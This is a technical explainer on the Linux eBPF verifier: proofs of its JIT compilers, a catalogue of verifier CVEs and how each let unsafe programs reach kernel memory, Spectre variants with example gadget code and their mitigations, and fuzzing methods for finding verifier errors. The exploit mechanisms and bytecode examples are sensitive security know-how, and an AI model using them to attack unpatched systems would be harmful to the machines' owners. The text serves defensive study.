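Several research groups have tried to prove that the translation is correct. *Jitk* (Wang, Lazar, Zeldovich, Chlipala and Tatlock, 2014) handled classic BPF filters for system calls. Its compiler was written in the proof assistant Coq (now named Rocq) and used CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, for the later stages of translation. The researchers proved that the machine code for any accepted filter behaves as the filter's bytecode prescribes and terminates within a bounded stack. Coq exports its programs to OCaml, so the compiler ran as a separate process outside the kernel, and the kernel had to trust that process and the OCaml software it depended on.

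Later projects worked on the compilers in the kernel itself. Nelson and colleagues reported in 2019 that Serval, a verification framework built on an automatic solver, helped them find 15 errors in Linux's eBPF compilers, nine in the RISC-V compiler and six in the 32-bit x86 compiler. Nelson, Van Geffen, Torlak and Wang followed this with Jitterbug in 2020.

Jitterbug breaks the problem down into single instructions. Let *s* ~ *t* mean that a machine state *t* correctly represents an eBPF state *s*, with every eBPF register's value in the machine register or memory location assigned to it. For each eBPF instruction *i*, the compiler must satisfy this condition:

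if *s* ~ *t* and *i* changes *s* to *s*′, then the code emitted for *i* changes *t* to some *t*′ with *s*′ ~ *t*′

The solver checks the condition for all possible register values and constants at once. If the condition holds for every instruction, it holds for any sequence of them. The specification also requires the machine code to make the same memory accesses and function calls as the bytecode, and to preserve the registers and stack memory that belong to the rest of the kernel.

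The researchers used Jitterbug to write and verify a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors, which Linux adopted. They also found and fixed 16 previously unknown errors in the existing compilers for 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, 32-bit and 64-bit x86, and 64-bit RISC-V. Nelson and Wang corrected a typical error in April 2020. An x86 instruction needs a prefix byte to name certain registers. When a program stored the lowest byte of R10, the compiler left it out, and the processor stored a byte of R4 instead.

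The 2021 branch error was already in both x86 compilers when Jitterbug checked them. Its proofs covered the code emitted for each instruction, but the error was in the procedure that repeats the passes and decides when to stop, so the proofs could be correct and still miss it.

JitSynth, presented in 2020 by Van Geffen and colleagues from the same group, generates a compiler instead of checking one. It takes interpreters for the source and target instruction sets, plus a description of how their states correspond, and searches for a sequence of target instructions equivalent to each source instruction. The generated compiler is correct with respect to those interpreters. JitSynth's compiler from eBPF to 64-bit RISC-V avoided all the known errors in Linux's compiler, but its machine code ran 1.82 times slower on average than the code Linux's compiler produced.

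A French-led group has verified complete eBPF systems for much smaller machines. CertrBPF (Yuan, Besson, Talpin and colleagues, 2022) is an interpreter for RIOT, an operating system for microcontrollers, many of which have no hardware memory protection. CertrBPF checks each memory access while the program runs. The researchers proved in Coq that no program can reach memory outside the regions it is allowed to use, and derived C code for which the same proof holds. This guarantee does not depend on a verifier like Linux's, but checking every access takes some time.

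In 2024, Yuan, Besson and Talpin added a verified JIT compiler for Arm microcontrollers. It compiles sequences of arithmetic instructions and leaves memory accesses and jumps to the interpreter, so programs run faster and keep their run-time checks. Linux compiles whole programs and omits most of these checks, so the proof does not apply to its compilers.

None of these proofs covers an entire compiler that Linux ships today. Jitterbug comes closest, but it verified the compilers as they were in 2020, and they have changed since. In Linux 7.3, even the 32-bit RISC-V compiler gained signed operations and 32-bit atomic instructions. The same release fixed another prefix error in the x86 compiler. In code that calculated the address of per-CPU data, the prefix omitted one bit of the destination register's number, so the result could go into the wrong register. To keep a proof valid, someone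 would have to rerun it, and often extend it, each time the compiler changed.

### The trusted components

The tools that prepare an eBPF program, such as clang and libbpf, do not have to be correct for the kernel to stay safe, because the verifier examines their output. The compiler that builds the kernel does, since nothing in the kernel checks its work. The guarantee rests on these components:

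| Component | What it must do correctly |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Reject every unsafe program |
| Helper prototypes and kfunc annotations | Describe each function's requirements and effects |
| BTF and the tools that generate it | Match the kernel's real types and signatures |
| Helpers and kfuncs | Behave safely for all arguments that the verifier allows |
| Map code | Keep every value within its allocated memory and valid while programs use it |
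| Rewriting after verification | Preserve the properties that the verifier established |
| JIT compiler or interpreter | Carry out each instruction as the verifier modelled it |
| Code that starts programs at each hook | Supply the context and pointers that the verifier assumed |
| Rest of the kernel and its compiler | Leave eBPF's code and data intact |
| Processor | Execute instructions as specified and keep protected data from leaking |

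## When has the verifier accepted unsafe programs?

Errors in the verifier itself have also let unsafe programs into the kernel. In most cases, the verifier's record of a register's possible values excludes the value the register holds when the program runs. For example, a program might read from an eight-byte array at an index that the verifier has recorded as 0, while the register holds 9. The verifier compares 0 with the size of the array and approves the access. Nothing checks the index again later, so the program reads past the end of the array.

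The verifier can also leave one branch of a conditional jump unchecked if it tracks a register's value incorrectly. For example, if it wrongly determines that a register must be 0, it may treat the branch for other values as unreachable.

Most of the errors below have CVE numbers, which identify entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known security flaws. An entry does not show that anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

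### Wrong numbers

CVE-2017-16995 came from how the verifier handled an instruction that loads a 32-bit constant into a 64-bit register. The 64-bit version of the instruction copies the constant's top bit into the register's upper half (sign extension), so −1 remains −1. The 32-bit version fills the upper half with zeros, so −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. The verifier used sign extension for both. If a program loaded −1 with the 32-bit version and then added 1 to the full register, the verifier recorded 0 while the register held 4,294,967,296.

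Jann Horn of Google wrote the fix, which Starovoitov sent out in December 2017. It replaces one line with seven that distinguish the two versions. A change that let programs use variable indexes into map values had introduced the error. From Linux 4.14, unprivileged users could exploit it unless an administrator had barred them from loading programs. Horn also had to write a different fix for Linux 4.4, which still tracked registers as 32-bit numbers.

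Another of Horn's repairs introduced an error. It made the verifier calculate 32-bit operations using all 64 bits, then keep only the lower 32 bits of the result. This works for addition, because carries only move upwards, but a right shift moves upper bits into the lower half. For example, suppose an eight-bit register with a four-bit lower half holds 16 (0001 0000). The lower half is 0, so shifting it right by one should give 0. The verifier's method would shift the whole number to get 8 (0000 1000), then keep the lower half, which is 8. Horn corrected this by cutting the inputs down to 32 bits before the operation.

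CVE-2020-8835 came from an attempt to improve precision. Linux 5.5 added a function to learn more from comparisons that test only the lower half of a register. It took the lower halves of the register's minimum and maximum and treated them as the limits of the lower half. In a patch sent to Starovoitov, Horn gave an example that also works in an eight-bit register:

| Step in the program | Verifier's record | Values that can occur |
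|---|---|---|
| Continue only if the number is at most 16 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 16 |
| Continue only if its lower half is at most 7 | 0 or 16 | 0 to 7, or 16 |
| Keep only the lower half | 0 | 0 to 7 |

The ends of the range [0, 16] are 0000 0000 and 0001 0000. Both have a lower half of 0, so the function treated the lower half as always 0. But across the range, the lower half takes every value from 0 to 15. By the last step, the verifier would approve the number as an index into an array with a single element, although it can be as high as 7. The function's method is correct only when both ends have the same upper half. For the range [18, 21], for example, the upper half is always 0001, and the lower half runs from 2 to 5.

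Two people found the error independently. Anatoly Trosinenko, who was testing the verifier with random programs, reported one that hung because the processor reached an instruction that the verifier had considered unreachable and replaced with a jump to itself. Manfred Paul demonstrated the error at the hacking contest Pwn2Own (Beattie, *CVE-2020-8835*, 2020). An attacker who could already run ordinary code on a machine could use the error to run code in the kernel, according to the contest's organiser (Zero Day Initiative, *(Pwn2Own) Linux Kernel eBPF Improper Input Validation Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, 2020).

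Borkmann first tried to correct the function, then realised that a correct version would do nothing. If the upper halves of the range's two ends differ, the ends give no information about the value's lower half. If they match, an earlier step has already narrowed the value as far as the ends allow. Any further narrowing by the faulty function was therefore unjustified. Borkmann removed it in a patch that Starovoitov merged. The function had also reached the older Linux 5.4, apparently because a machine-learning system that selects fixes for older kernels had misclassified it as a fix.

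The proper solution, already in progress, was to track a separate range for the lower 32 bits of each register, which Fastabend added in Linux 5.7. Starovoitov merged the patches, which came with tests for programs that mix 32-bit and 64-bit operations. The patches also contained the error behind CVE-2021-3490.

This error affected bitwise operations on two registers whose lower halves were both known constants. The 32-bit code did not update the lower half's range because, according to a comment, the 64-bit code would do so, but the 64-bit code did so only if both registers were known in full. Suppose the lower halves are 1 and 2 and the upper half of one register is unknown. In binary, 01 AND 10 is 00, so the lower half of the result is 0. The verifier's tnum was correct, and the verifier used it to lower the range's maximum to 0. But it kept the old minimum of 1, which left the impossible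 range [1, 0].

Such a contradiction is harmless on a branch that never runs, but here the instruction did run and the value was 0, so any bounds that the verifier later calculated from [1, 0] could be false. Cascardo (2021) reported in *CVE-2021-3490* that Paul had found a program could use the error to read and write outside its permitted memory. The error had affected AND and OR since Linux 5.7, and XOR since 5.10. Borkmann's fix sets the 32-bit range to the known constant.

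Borkmann traced at least three more errors to the same change. One made the verifier derive wrong unsigned 32-bit bounds from the 64-bit ones. Another let a constant have inconsistent ranges. Pointer arithmetic with such a constant made the verifier treat the resulting address as an ordinary number, which a program could store in a map for user space to read. A third made the verifier delete instructions it wrongly treated as dead, so even a harmless program could behave incorrectly. A patch sent to Starovoitov in March 2026 was still correcting inconsistencies between 32-bit and 64-bit bounds, although its example produced an internal warning and not an unsafe program.

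In 2024, a warning from Google's Buzzer, a tool that generates random eBPF programs, led researchers to the vulnerability CVE-2024-41003. The warning reported a register whose minimum was greater than its maximum, though GitHub's *GHSA-hfqc-63c7-rj9f* says this contradiction was not itself the vulnerability. When a program compares a register with a constant, the verifier puts the constant into a temporary register record and refines the bounds on both sides of the comparison. It used the same temporary record for both branches, so refinement on one branch could corrupt the bounds on the other. The fix gives each branch its own record.

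CVE-2026-72111 arose because the verifier failed to discard a register's old bounds when a program loaded a hook's return value into it. Some security programs can read the return value of the hook they are attached to, and the verifier has a range of possible return values for each hook. On such a load, the verifier intersected the hook's range with the register's previous range. Suppose the register held 0 and the hook returns 0 to allow an operation or a negative error number to refuse it. The intersection contains only 0, so the verifier treated the new value as 0, even though the processor might load −13. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) notes that the other branch of the same code already reset the register first. The fix adds that reset to the faulty branch.

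### Wrong pointer types

In CVE-2022-23222, the verifier allowed arithmetic on pointers that might be null. The helper `bpf_ringbuf_reserve` reserves space in a ring buffer, a queue that carries data to user space, and returns null if it can't. When a program tests one copy of the result for null, the verifier applies the outcome to every copy, as it does for map lookups. This is sound only while the copies hold the same value. A program could add 1 to one copy of a null result, making it 1 so that it passed the null test. The verifier then treated the other copy as a valid pointer, although it was still null.

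The verifier therefore has to forbid arithmetic on any pointer that may be null. It did this with a list of pointer types, but Borkmann found that three changes had added new types without extending the list. The fix for older kernels replaced the list with a test that covers every type that may be null, including any added later. For Linux 5.17, Starovoitov merged a change by Hao Luo that made "may be null" a flag that can accompany any pointer type. This fixed the error as a side effect.

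The related CVE-2021-4204 was in the helpers that submit or discard reserved ring-buffer space. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of eBPF's memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, traces it to the helpers' prototypes, which required a pointer to reserved memory but had no size argument for the verifier to check. A program could reserve 64 bytes and pass the helper a pointer 128 bytes past the start, and the helper would treat the data there as part of the ring buffer.

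### Paths skipped by mistake

Pruning errors can let an unsafe program through even when the verifier calculates every value correctly. In CVE-2023-2163, the verifier failed to mark a register as precise. Buzzer had generated a program that performed random arithmetic and jumps, added the resulting R6 to a map pointer, and wrote a value through that pointer. If user space could not then find the value in the map, the write might have gone elsewhere. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Lessons from the buzz* explains that R6 was 0 on the path the verifier explored first, so the write was safe there.

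The verifier had not marked another register that determined whether R6 became 0. It therefore ignored that register's value when comparing states, and pruned a later path on which R6 was not 0. The error could let a program access any kernel memory and escape from a container. It affected Linux 5.4 and later, and Freexian's *CVE-2023-2163* places the fix in Linux 6.3.

A similar gap turned up in 2026 in the verifier's handling of atomic fetch operations, which change a value in memory and return the old one in one uninterruptible step. If a later check depends on the returned value, the verifier has to carry the precision mark back from the register to the memory location that supplied it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009*, incorrect tracking of these operations could make the verifier prune paths that were not equivalent.

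CVE-2026-53081 concerned the links between registers that differ by a constant. The verifier records each link with an id, and because the same link may have different ids in two states, it has to match the ids consistently when it compares them. Suppose that in the saved state R2 is always R1 + 4, so a test that limits R1 also limits R2. In the new state, R2 is R3 + 4 and is unrelated to R1. If the verifier treats these states as equivalent, it accepts an access that uses R2 even though the test on R1 no longer protects it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081*, the matching was inconsistent for these registers, so pruning could succeed when it should have failed.

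### What the errors have in common

The ten CVEs fall into three groups according to which part of the verifier was at fault:

| Error | Part at fault | Feature involved |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-16995 | Value tracking | Variable indexes into map values |
| CVE-2020-8835 | Value tracking | Tighter bounds after 32-bit comparisons |
| CVE-2021-3490 | Value tracking | Separate 32-bit ranges |
| CVE-2024-41003 | Value tracking | Refinement of both sides of a comparison |
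| CVE-2026-72111 | Value tracking | Known ranges for hook return values |
| CVE-2021-4204 | Pointer typing | Ring-buffer helpers |
| CVE-2022-23222 | Pointer typing | New types of pointer that may be null |
| CVE-2023-2163 | Pruning | Precision marks |
| CVE-2026-43009 | Pruning | Precision marks |
| CVE-2026-53081 | Pruning | Links between registers |

Each feature in the right-hand column lets programs do more, lets the verifier accept more programs, or lets it finish sooner. A verifier that tracked only constants and never pruned would have avoided most of these errors, but it would have rejected most of the programs people now run. Huang and colleagues found that the verifier had grown to more than 22,000 lines by Linux 6.11, about eleven times its original size.

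Many of the errors also arose where two pieces of code had to stay consistent. The 32-bit code relied on the 64-bit code to update a range, and the check on pointer arithmetic used a list that developers had to extend. Precision marks have to follow every instruction that can move a value, so a developer who adds or changes an instruction has to remember to handle them. Fixes that remove the need for consistency, such as the flag for null pointers, protect against later mistakes of the same kind, while fixes that only add another condition do not.

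Huang and colleagues instead divide the weaknesses into three classes: checks that exist but are wrong, such as the pruning in CVE-2023-2163; checks that are missing, as in CVE-2021-4204; and faults outside the bytecode, mainly in helpers. Only the first two classes are errors in the verifier's analysis of programs.

### How many errors there are, and how serious

The survey counted 325 memory-error bugs that syzbot had reported in the eBPF subsystem, 169 of them since 2023. Of the 325, 45 were still unfixed. All of them came from generated programs that the verifier had accepted. The survey cites these counts as evidence that the verifier is weak, but they cover the whole subsystem, and in many cases the fault could lie in a map or a helper. More reports may also result from more testing.

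Huang and colleagues mention 46 CVEs from 2024 in the verifier alone. They describe the kernel's maintainers as reluctant to assign CVE numbers, but since February 2024 the kernel project has itself issued them for almost any fix that might affect security. A program that demonstrates the fault is stronger evidence than a CVE number. The researchers found 102 memory-safety errors from 2024 across the whole eBPF subsystem that had such a program, 17 with CVE numbers and 85 from syzbot.

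The survey also used a separate static analysis to estimate how much of an ordinary eBPF program might need extra protection. The analysis covered 31 programs from the Linux kernel and 126 from BCC, a popular collection of eBPF tools. It failed to prove safety for 1.62% to 3.74% of memory operations, compared with 8.81% in a set of ordinary C programs. The result is a range because the analysis lacked the sizes and types of kernel objects such as maps. These operations are not known errors, and the verifier may have been correct to accept them.

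The severity of a verifier error depends heavily on who may load programs. The error may give an ordinary account full control of the machine if any user can load them, but if only administrators can, an attacker needs extensive rights to exploit it. *Linux Kernel eBPF Improper Input Validation Vulnerability* (wang, 2022), which announced CVE-2022-23222, noted twice that most Linux distributions did not let unprivileged users load programs by default.

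Official scores, which run from 0 to 10, reflect this difference. BellSoft's *CVE-2022-23222* (2022) gives that error 7.8 on the assumption that the attacker needs few rights, while Oracle's *CVE-2022-23222* (2022) gives it 6.7 on the assumption that the attacker needs extensive rights, with every other factor the same. Red Hat rates CVE-2026-53081 as moderate because only the root user can load eBPF programs on its enterprise system. Organisations can also disagree about the harm. Red Hat gives the atomic-fetch error 5.5 because it counts only a threat to the system's availability, while the score of 7.8 in the central CVE record also covers threats to the secrecy and integrity of data.

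An error can receive the highest score without evidence that anyone has exploited it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-2163* (2023) gives the pruning error a score of 10 but shows that it is not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2023-2163*, only privileged users can exploit the error under Red Hat's default settings. GCVE's *CVE-2023-2163* (2023) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA still recorded its exploitation as "none" in February 2025. These records cover only detected and reported attacks, so they can't rule out one that nobody noticed.

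## How can speculative execution leak data from a program that passed the check?

In January 2018, researchers published a group of attacks named Spectre, which succeed even when the verifier's analysis is correct for every run of a program. They work because a processor also executes instructions that the program never reaches. The processor discards the results, but an attacker can measure the traces they leave.

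### Running ahead of a branch

Reading a value from main memory can take several hundred processor cycles. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that when a conditional jump depends on that value, the processor guesses which way the jump will go based on earlier jumps, saves its registers and continues along the guessed path instead of waiting. This is called speculative execution. If the guess was right, the processor keeps the results. Otherwise, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path, so the program computes the same result either way.

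The processor does not restore its cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Anything it read while speculating stays there, and a later read of the same data is measurably faster. This matters for an ordinary bounds-checked read:

```c
if (i < size) {
    v = a[i];
    t = b[(v & 1) * 256];
}
```

Suppose `a` has 12 elements. An attacker runs the code many times with valid indexes, then passes 1,000 when `size` is not in the cache. The processor predicts that the test will succeed again. It reads `a[1000]`, which lies outside the array and might be part of a password, then reads either `b[0]` or `b[256]`, depending on the lowest bit of that value. When `size` arrives, the processor discards both results, but one of the two elements of `b` is now in the cache. The attacker times a read of each, and the faster one reveals the bit.

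The verifier correctly records `i` as a number from 0 to 11 inside the braces, because the program only enters them when `i` is in that range. But the processor speculatively performs the read with `i` = 1,000, on a path the program does not take. The verifier narrows a range after a comparison because it assumes the comparison decides which branch runs, whereas during speculation the processor's guess decides. Kocher and colleagues list static analysis among the security methods whose assumptions Spectre violates.

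### Guesses about branches, jumps and stores

The attack above is the branch variant, which Horn (2018) demonstrated with eBPF. Horn's team at Google had reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The team had not found an exploitable instance of the pattern in existing code, but they could write one in eBPF because the kernel then let ordinary users load packet filters. On an Intel server processor, the attack read kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second. Reading the whole 4 GiB range within its reach would have taken about 25 days at that rate, so an attacker would have had to search for particular secrets.

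The indirect-jump variant exploits jumps that take their destination from a register or from memory. The processor has to guess the destination, and an attacker can train it to guess the address of useful kernel code. Horn's demonstration ran inside a virtual machine and read the host kernel's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second. It needed kernel code that would read a secret and leave a trace in the cache, and the eBPF interpreter could do both. The interpreter does not check its bytecode because the verifier has normally done so already, but the attack made the processor run the interpreter speculatively on bytecode that had never been verified. This worked even though the virtual machine had no legitimate way to start the interpreter, because the attack only needed the interpreter's code to be present in the host's memory.

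In the store-bypass variant, the processor may perform a load before an earlier store whose address it has not yet computed, predicting that the two addresses differ. If they are the same, the load returns the old value. An eBPF program can put a number in a stack slot, overwrite it with a pointer, load the slot and read from the resulting address. The verifier correctly records that the slot holds a pointer, but the processor may briefly use the old number as the address.

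### Masking indexes and offsets

Starovoitov wrote a defence for array maps in January 2018. The kernel rounds an array's size up to a power of two and applies a mask to the index after the bounds check. An array of 12 elements gets room for 16, and the mask is 15 (binary 1111). A bitwise AND with the mask turns the index 1,000 into 8, so even a speculative read stays inside the array's memory. The mask works where the bounds check fails because the processor guesses the result of the check but calculates the AND.

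This protected lookups by index, but a program can also take a pointer to a map value or to its stack and add a number to it. In January 2019, Starovoitov approved a patch by Borkmann that covers this arithmetic. The verifier calculates a limit for each variable offset and inserts instructions that leave an offset within the limit unchanged and replace any other with 0. With a limit of 7, they work like this:

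| Inserted step | Offset 5 | Offset 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the offset from the limit | 2 | −2 |
| OR with the offset | 7 | −1 |
| Negate | −7 | 1 |
| Copy the sign bit into all 64 bits | all ones | all zeros |
| AND with the offset | 5 | 0 |

These steps contain no jumps, so the processor has no branch to guess.

Replacing an offset with 0 can itself take a pointer out of bounds. If a program repeatedly moves a pointer forward by 4,096 and back by a variable amount, and the mask cancels the backward moves, the pointer keeps advancing. The verifier therefore also simulates the rest of the program with an offset of 0 and rejects any access that would then be out of bounds. Borkmann temporarily applied the defence to privileged programs to measure its effect. The verifier rejected none of the programs tested, which came from Cilium, the load balancer Katran and the kernel's own tests.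 Most did not grow, and the largest program in an older Cilium file went from 2,576 instructions to 2,582.

According to a 2025 commit that Starovoitov merged, programs subject to the defence may add variable offsets only to pointers to the stack or to map values. Constant offsets need no mask.

The masks, which were meant to prevent leaks, introduced a soundness error. Within a day of Borkmann's posting, Horn replied that a program could use the same addition instruction for a pointer on one path and for an ordinary number on another. The inserted instructions then changed the number in real runs. The verifier did not account for this change, and a program could use the discrepancy to read and write kernel memory. The verifier now rejects programs that mix the two uses.

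More corrections followed in 2021. Piotr Krysiuk and Borkmann fixed an off-by-one error in a limit. If the limit came out as 0, a program could speculatively read from a 4-gigabyte window of memory. Another fix, which Starovoitov approved, based the limit on the largest value the offset itself can have. The limit had been the greatest distance a pointer could validly move, but under speculation a pointer could still end up almost a full map value out of bounds. Krysiuk also found that the defences did not cover uninitialised stack memory, according to a commit that Starovoitov approved. A speculative read could still reveal old kernel data there, including addresses.

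### Paths that only the processor takes

Masks keep offsets within bounds, but they do not stop the processor from using a number as a pointer. In this fragment, `p` starts as a valid pointer and `n` is a number that the attacker controls:

```c
if (x == 0)
    p = n;
if (x == 1)
    v = *p;
```

No real run executes both statements. The verifier follows each possible case for `x`, finds that `p` is still a valid pointer whenever the program reads through it, and accepts the code. But if the processor has to wait for `x`, it may guess that both tests succeed and read from the address `n`. Kirzner and Morrison found in *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) that neither the verifier nor the JIT compiler accounted for this, so an unprivileged user could read kernel memory even with all the other defences on. Horn had said in his 2019 reply to Borkmann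 that he suspected a gap of this kind, but he had not tested it.

The verifier missed the leak because it skipped branches that no real run can take. A fix by Borkmann, which Starovoitov approved in 2021, makes it follow those branches too and mark the paths as speculative. On these paths, it also discards the information it had tracked about the compared registers, since a branch misprediction makes that information unreliable. The verifier may not use a state from a speculative path to prune a real one.

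This closed the gap, but any forbidden operation on a speculative path now caused the verifier to reject the whole program. For example:

```
r0 = 0
r1 = 0
if r1 == 0 goto out       // always jumps
r0 = *(u8 *)(r2 + 0)      // r2 holds no valid pointer
out: exit
```

The load never runs, and before 2021 the verifier ignored it. The fix made the verifier examine the load and reject the program if an unprivileged user submitted it.

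### Removing the interpreter and stopping stale loads

Horn's indirect-jump attack used the interpreter, so Starovoitov added a build option in January 2018 that leaves it out of the kernel. The kernel then has to compile every eBPF program, which is possible only on processors with a JIT compiler. Removing the interpreter takes away a convenient tool for attackers, but compiled programs still contain indirect jumps, for instance where they make tail calls. *You Cannot Always Win the Race* (2022) used a tail call to attack a defence that places a barrier, an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead, immediately before each indirect jump. By then the kernel had stopped letting unprivileged users load eBPF programs by default, after an earlier indirect-jump attack called Branch History Injection.

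Starovoitov's May 2018 defence against store bypass inserts a quick store of zero before a store that might be slow. If a load overtakes the slow store, it should then find zero instead of the attacker's number. This relied on the quick store finishing in time, which was not guaranteed, according to a 2021 commit that Starovoitov approved. The commit makes the verifier place a barrier after risky stores, using an internal eBPF instruction called `nospec` from another patch he approved. On x86, the JIT compiler translates `nospec` into `lfence`. On 64-bit Arm, it initially produced nothing, because the processor's firmware already handles store bypass for the whole kernel.

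### VeriFence and the barriers of 2025

Luis Gerhorst of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and other researchers examined how many programs the 2021 analysis of speculative paths affected, using 364 compiled files from the kernel's samples and tests and from projects such as Cilium and BCC. The verifier would reject 31% to 54% of the programs if an unprivileged user loaded them, according to Starovoitov's *Merge branch 'bpf-mitigate-spectre-v1-using-barriers'* (2025). Many of these programs need administrative rights anyway, so the figures show how restrictive the defence was, not how many users it blocked. A user who needed a rejected program could turn off the defences, but that exposed the whole system.

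Their system, VeriFence (2024), uses barriers to avoid these rejections. Starovoitov merged Gerhorst's version for Linux in June 2025. The verifier still follows speculative paths, and if it finds nothing forbidden on them, it adds nothing. If it does find a forbidden operation, it places a `nospec` before that instruction and stops following the path:

```
r0 = 0
r1 = 0
if r1 == 0 goto out
nospec                    // inserted by the verifier
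r0 = *(u8 *)(r2 + 0)
out: exit
```

The processor may still predict that the jump will not happen, but it cannot go past the barrier until all earlier instructions have finished. By then the prediction has proved wrong, and the processor continues at `out` without starting the load, so the verifier can accept the program. The verifier can also stop checking any other speculative path that reaches the barrier, which saves work. It still rejects a program with a forbidden operation on a real path, because a barrier only delays instructions that the program really executes.

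This relies on the barrier stopping every kind of later instruction. Gerhorst confirmed that it does by checking the documentation for Intel, AMD, Arm and PowerPC processors. The patches therefore also made the compiler for 64-bit Arm produce a real barrier for `nospec`.

In the researchers' tests, VeriFence reduced rejections of application programs from 54% to zero. Gerhorst expected the Linux patches to resolve most rejections, and got similar results when repeating the main tests on Linux 6.14. Tracing and profiling programs took 0% to 62% longer than without Spectre defences. The network load balancer Loxilb was 14% slower with the SCTP protocol, but not significantly slower with the more common TCP. These slowdowns affect only programs that the verifier previously rejected.

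The change weakened protection on some less common processors, because rejecting a program works on any machine, while a barrier works only where the JIT compiler produces one. Gerhorst knew of one vulnerable architecture without this support, MIPS, where unprivileged loading is off by default. Gerhorst could not establish whether several other architectures without it were vulnerable. LWN's *Weekly Edition for May 8, 2025* (2025) questioned whether the benefit justified a more complicated verifier, since eBPF's developers had largely given up on unprivileged programs.

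### Who is protected

In the code from Starovoitov's merge, the verifier skips its branch and store-bypass defences if the user loading the program has `CAP_PERFMON`, a performance-monitoring right that root normally has. It also skips them if the administrator has turned off the kernel's processor defences, or if the JIT compiler reports that the processor does not need them. The defences therefore protect against unprivileged users, where an administrator still allows them to load programs, and against users who have limited eBPF rights without `CAP_PERFMON`.

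The exemption is based on the assumption that a user with `CAP_PERFMON` has little to gain from Spectre, because tracing programs can read kernel memory directly. But someone other than the person who loads a program may supply its input. An administrator could load a legitimate networking program that contains a vulnerable array read, and an attacker could then choose the index by sending packets. The attacker would also need a way to measure the cache, which makes this harder than loading a malicious program, but the verifier adds no mask or barrier to prevent it. Programmers would have to find the vulnerable pattern themselves. *Study and detection of Spectre vulnerabilities in eBPF C code* (Vantaggi, 2026) addresses this problem at the source-code level.

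## How far has the verifier been tested and proved correct?

When the verifier accepts an unsafe program, the program loads normally, and any harm may appear only with particular map contents, or never. This makes such errors hard to find by fuzzing, which means running software on many generated inputs and looking for failures. *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle*, from the Linux Plumbers Conference, notes that fuzzers are good at finding memory errors, deadlocks and kernel warnings but poor at finding cases where the verifier wrongly accepts a program. To find those, a fuzzer also needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether the verifier gave the right answer for a particular program.

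### Making a wrong acceptance visible

One way to test the verifier is to run programs it has accepted and look for signs that it was wrong. Google's Buzzer, which exposed the pruning error CVE-2023-2163, does this and can test about 700 programs per second, according to *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025). This method can miss errors because many wrongly accepted programs do nothing unusual on a particular run.

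BVF, another fuzzer, generates programs with enough structure to pass the verifier and adds checks to them that report bad memory accesses at run time. Without such additions, KASAN, the kernel's own memory checker, does not check an eBPF program's loads and stores. KASAN reserves an eighth of memory to record which bytes are valid to access, and the C compiler inserts a check of those records before each load and store, as Lothoré (2026) explains in *Adding KASAN support to eBPF*. The JIT compiler, which produces an eBPF program's machine code, inserts no such checks. Lothoré has been adding them and had a working but incomplete version by May 2026, according to *Driving eBPF Performance and Stability* (Lothoré, 2026). Memory checks still miss errors that leak a kernel address, because the program reads only memory it is allowed to read.

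State embedding, presented at the OSDI conference in 2024, exposes an error without waiting for the program to do any damage. The fuzzer runs an accepted program, records the values its variables really take, and inserts a test for those values followed by a forbidden operation. Suppose R1 holds 9 at some point, but the verifier has recorded it as 0:

```
if r1 != 9 goto out
r10 = 0                // forbidden: R10 is read-only
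out: ...
```

A sound verifier must allow for R1 being 9, so it examines the write to R10 and rejects the new program. The faulty verifier treats the write as unreachable and accepts the program, which proves that its record excludes a value that R1 takes.

The full method combines several values into one number before testing it, which makes it less precise because the verifier may have the wrong range for one value and still allow the right combined number. A failed test also doesn't show which instruction the verifier handled wrongly. The researchers reported 15 errors, 12 of which made the verifier accept programs it should have rejected. Lyu and colleagues could trace only 11 of the 15 through the kernel's mailing lists, and the tool is not open source.

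Chaignon posted a draft of a more direct method in December 2025, based on an idea from Dmitry Vyukov, the creator of the kernel fuzzer syzkaller. The kernel saves the verifier's description of each register at pruning points, then compares it with the register's real value when the program runs. In the example from the slides, a program stores −44 on the stack and loads it into R6. The verifier recorded R6's value as 4,294,967,252, which has the same lower 32 bits as −44 but zeros in the upper 32. At run time, the kernel printed a warning that named R6 and its real value.

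The draft worked only in the interpreter and did not support programs with several functions. It compared ranges and tnums, so it would not detect cases where the verifier treated one type of pointer as another.

### Testing against a specification

All these methods learn from accepted programs, so they cannot normally detect a false rejection, because a rejected program never runs. Lyu and colleagues built a fuzzer named Veritas that gets its answers from a written specification instead. The specification has about 2,000 lines in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with conditions that a solver can check. For each eBPF instruction, it defines what the instruction does and what must be true beforehand. For example, an instruction that inverts the bits of a register requires that:

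- the register is not R10;
- the program has already written to the register;
- the register holds a number, not a pointer, unless the user has the right to see kernel addresses.

Veritas generates a short eBPF program and translates each instruction into the matching Dafny function. A solver then checks whether every condition holds for all possible inputs. The solver works with exact values instead of ranges and tnums, so it does not share the verifier's imprecision. If the solver and the verifier disagree, one of them is wrong.

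Over three months of intermittent fuzzing, the researchers found 15 errors. The verifier accepted unsafe programs in three cases and rejected safe ones in nine. In one case it allowed atomic instructions on a program's private stack, where they serve no purpose. Memory and undefined-behaviour checkers caught the other two errors in the verifier's C code. Kernel developers acknowledged 12 of the 15 and had fixed eight when the paper appeared.

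The most serious error was in pruning. Here R3 points to an eight-byte region and R2 can hold any number:

```
r1 = r10
if r0 == 0 goto other
*(u64 *)(r1 - 120) = 0
goto join
other: *(u64 *)(r1 - 120) = r2
join: r2 = *(u64 *)(r1 - 120)
r3 += r2
*(u64 *)(r3 + 0) = r4
```

The verifier should have marked the stack slot as precise, because its value determines where the last line writes. It marked slots accessed through R10 but not those accessed through a copy of R10, such as R1. After checking the branch that stores 0, it treated the other branch as equivalent and skipped checking the rest of it. A user with only the basic right to load eBPF programs could then write to any kernel address.

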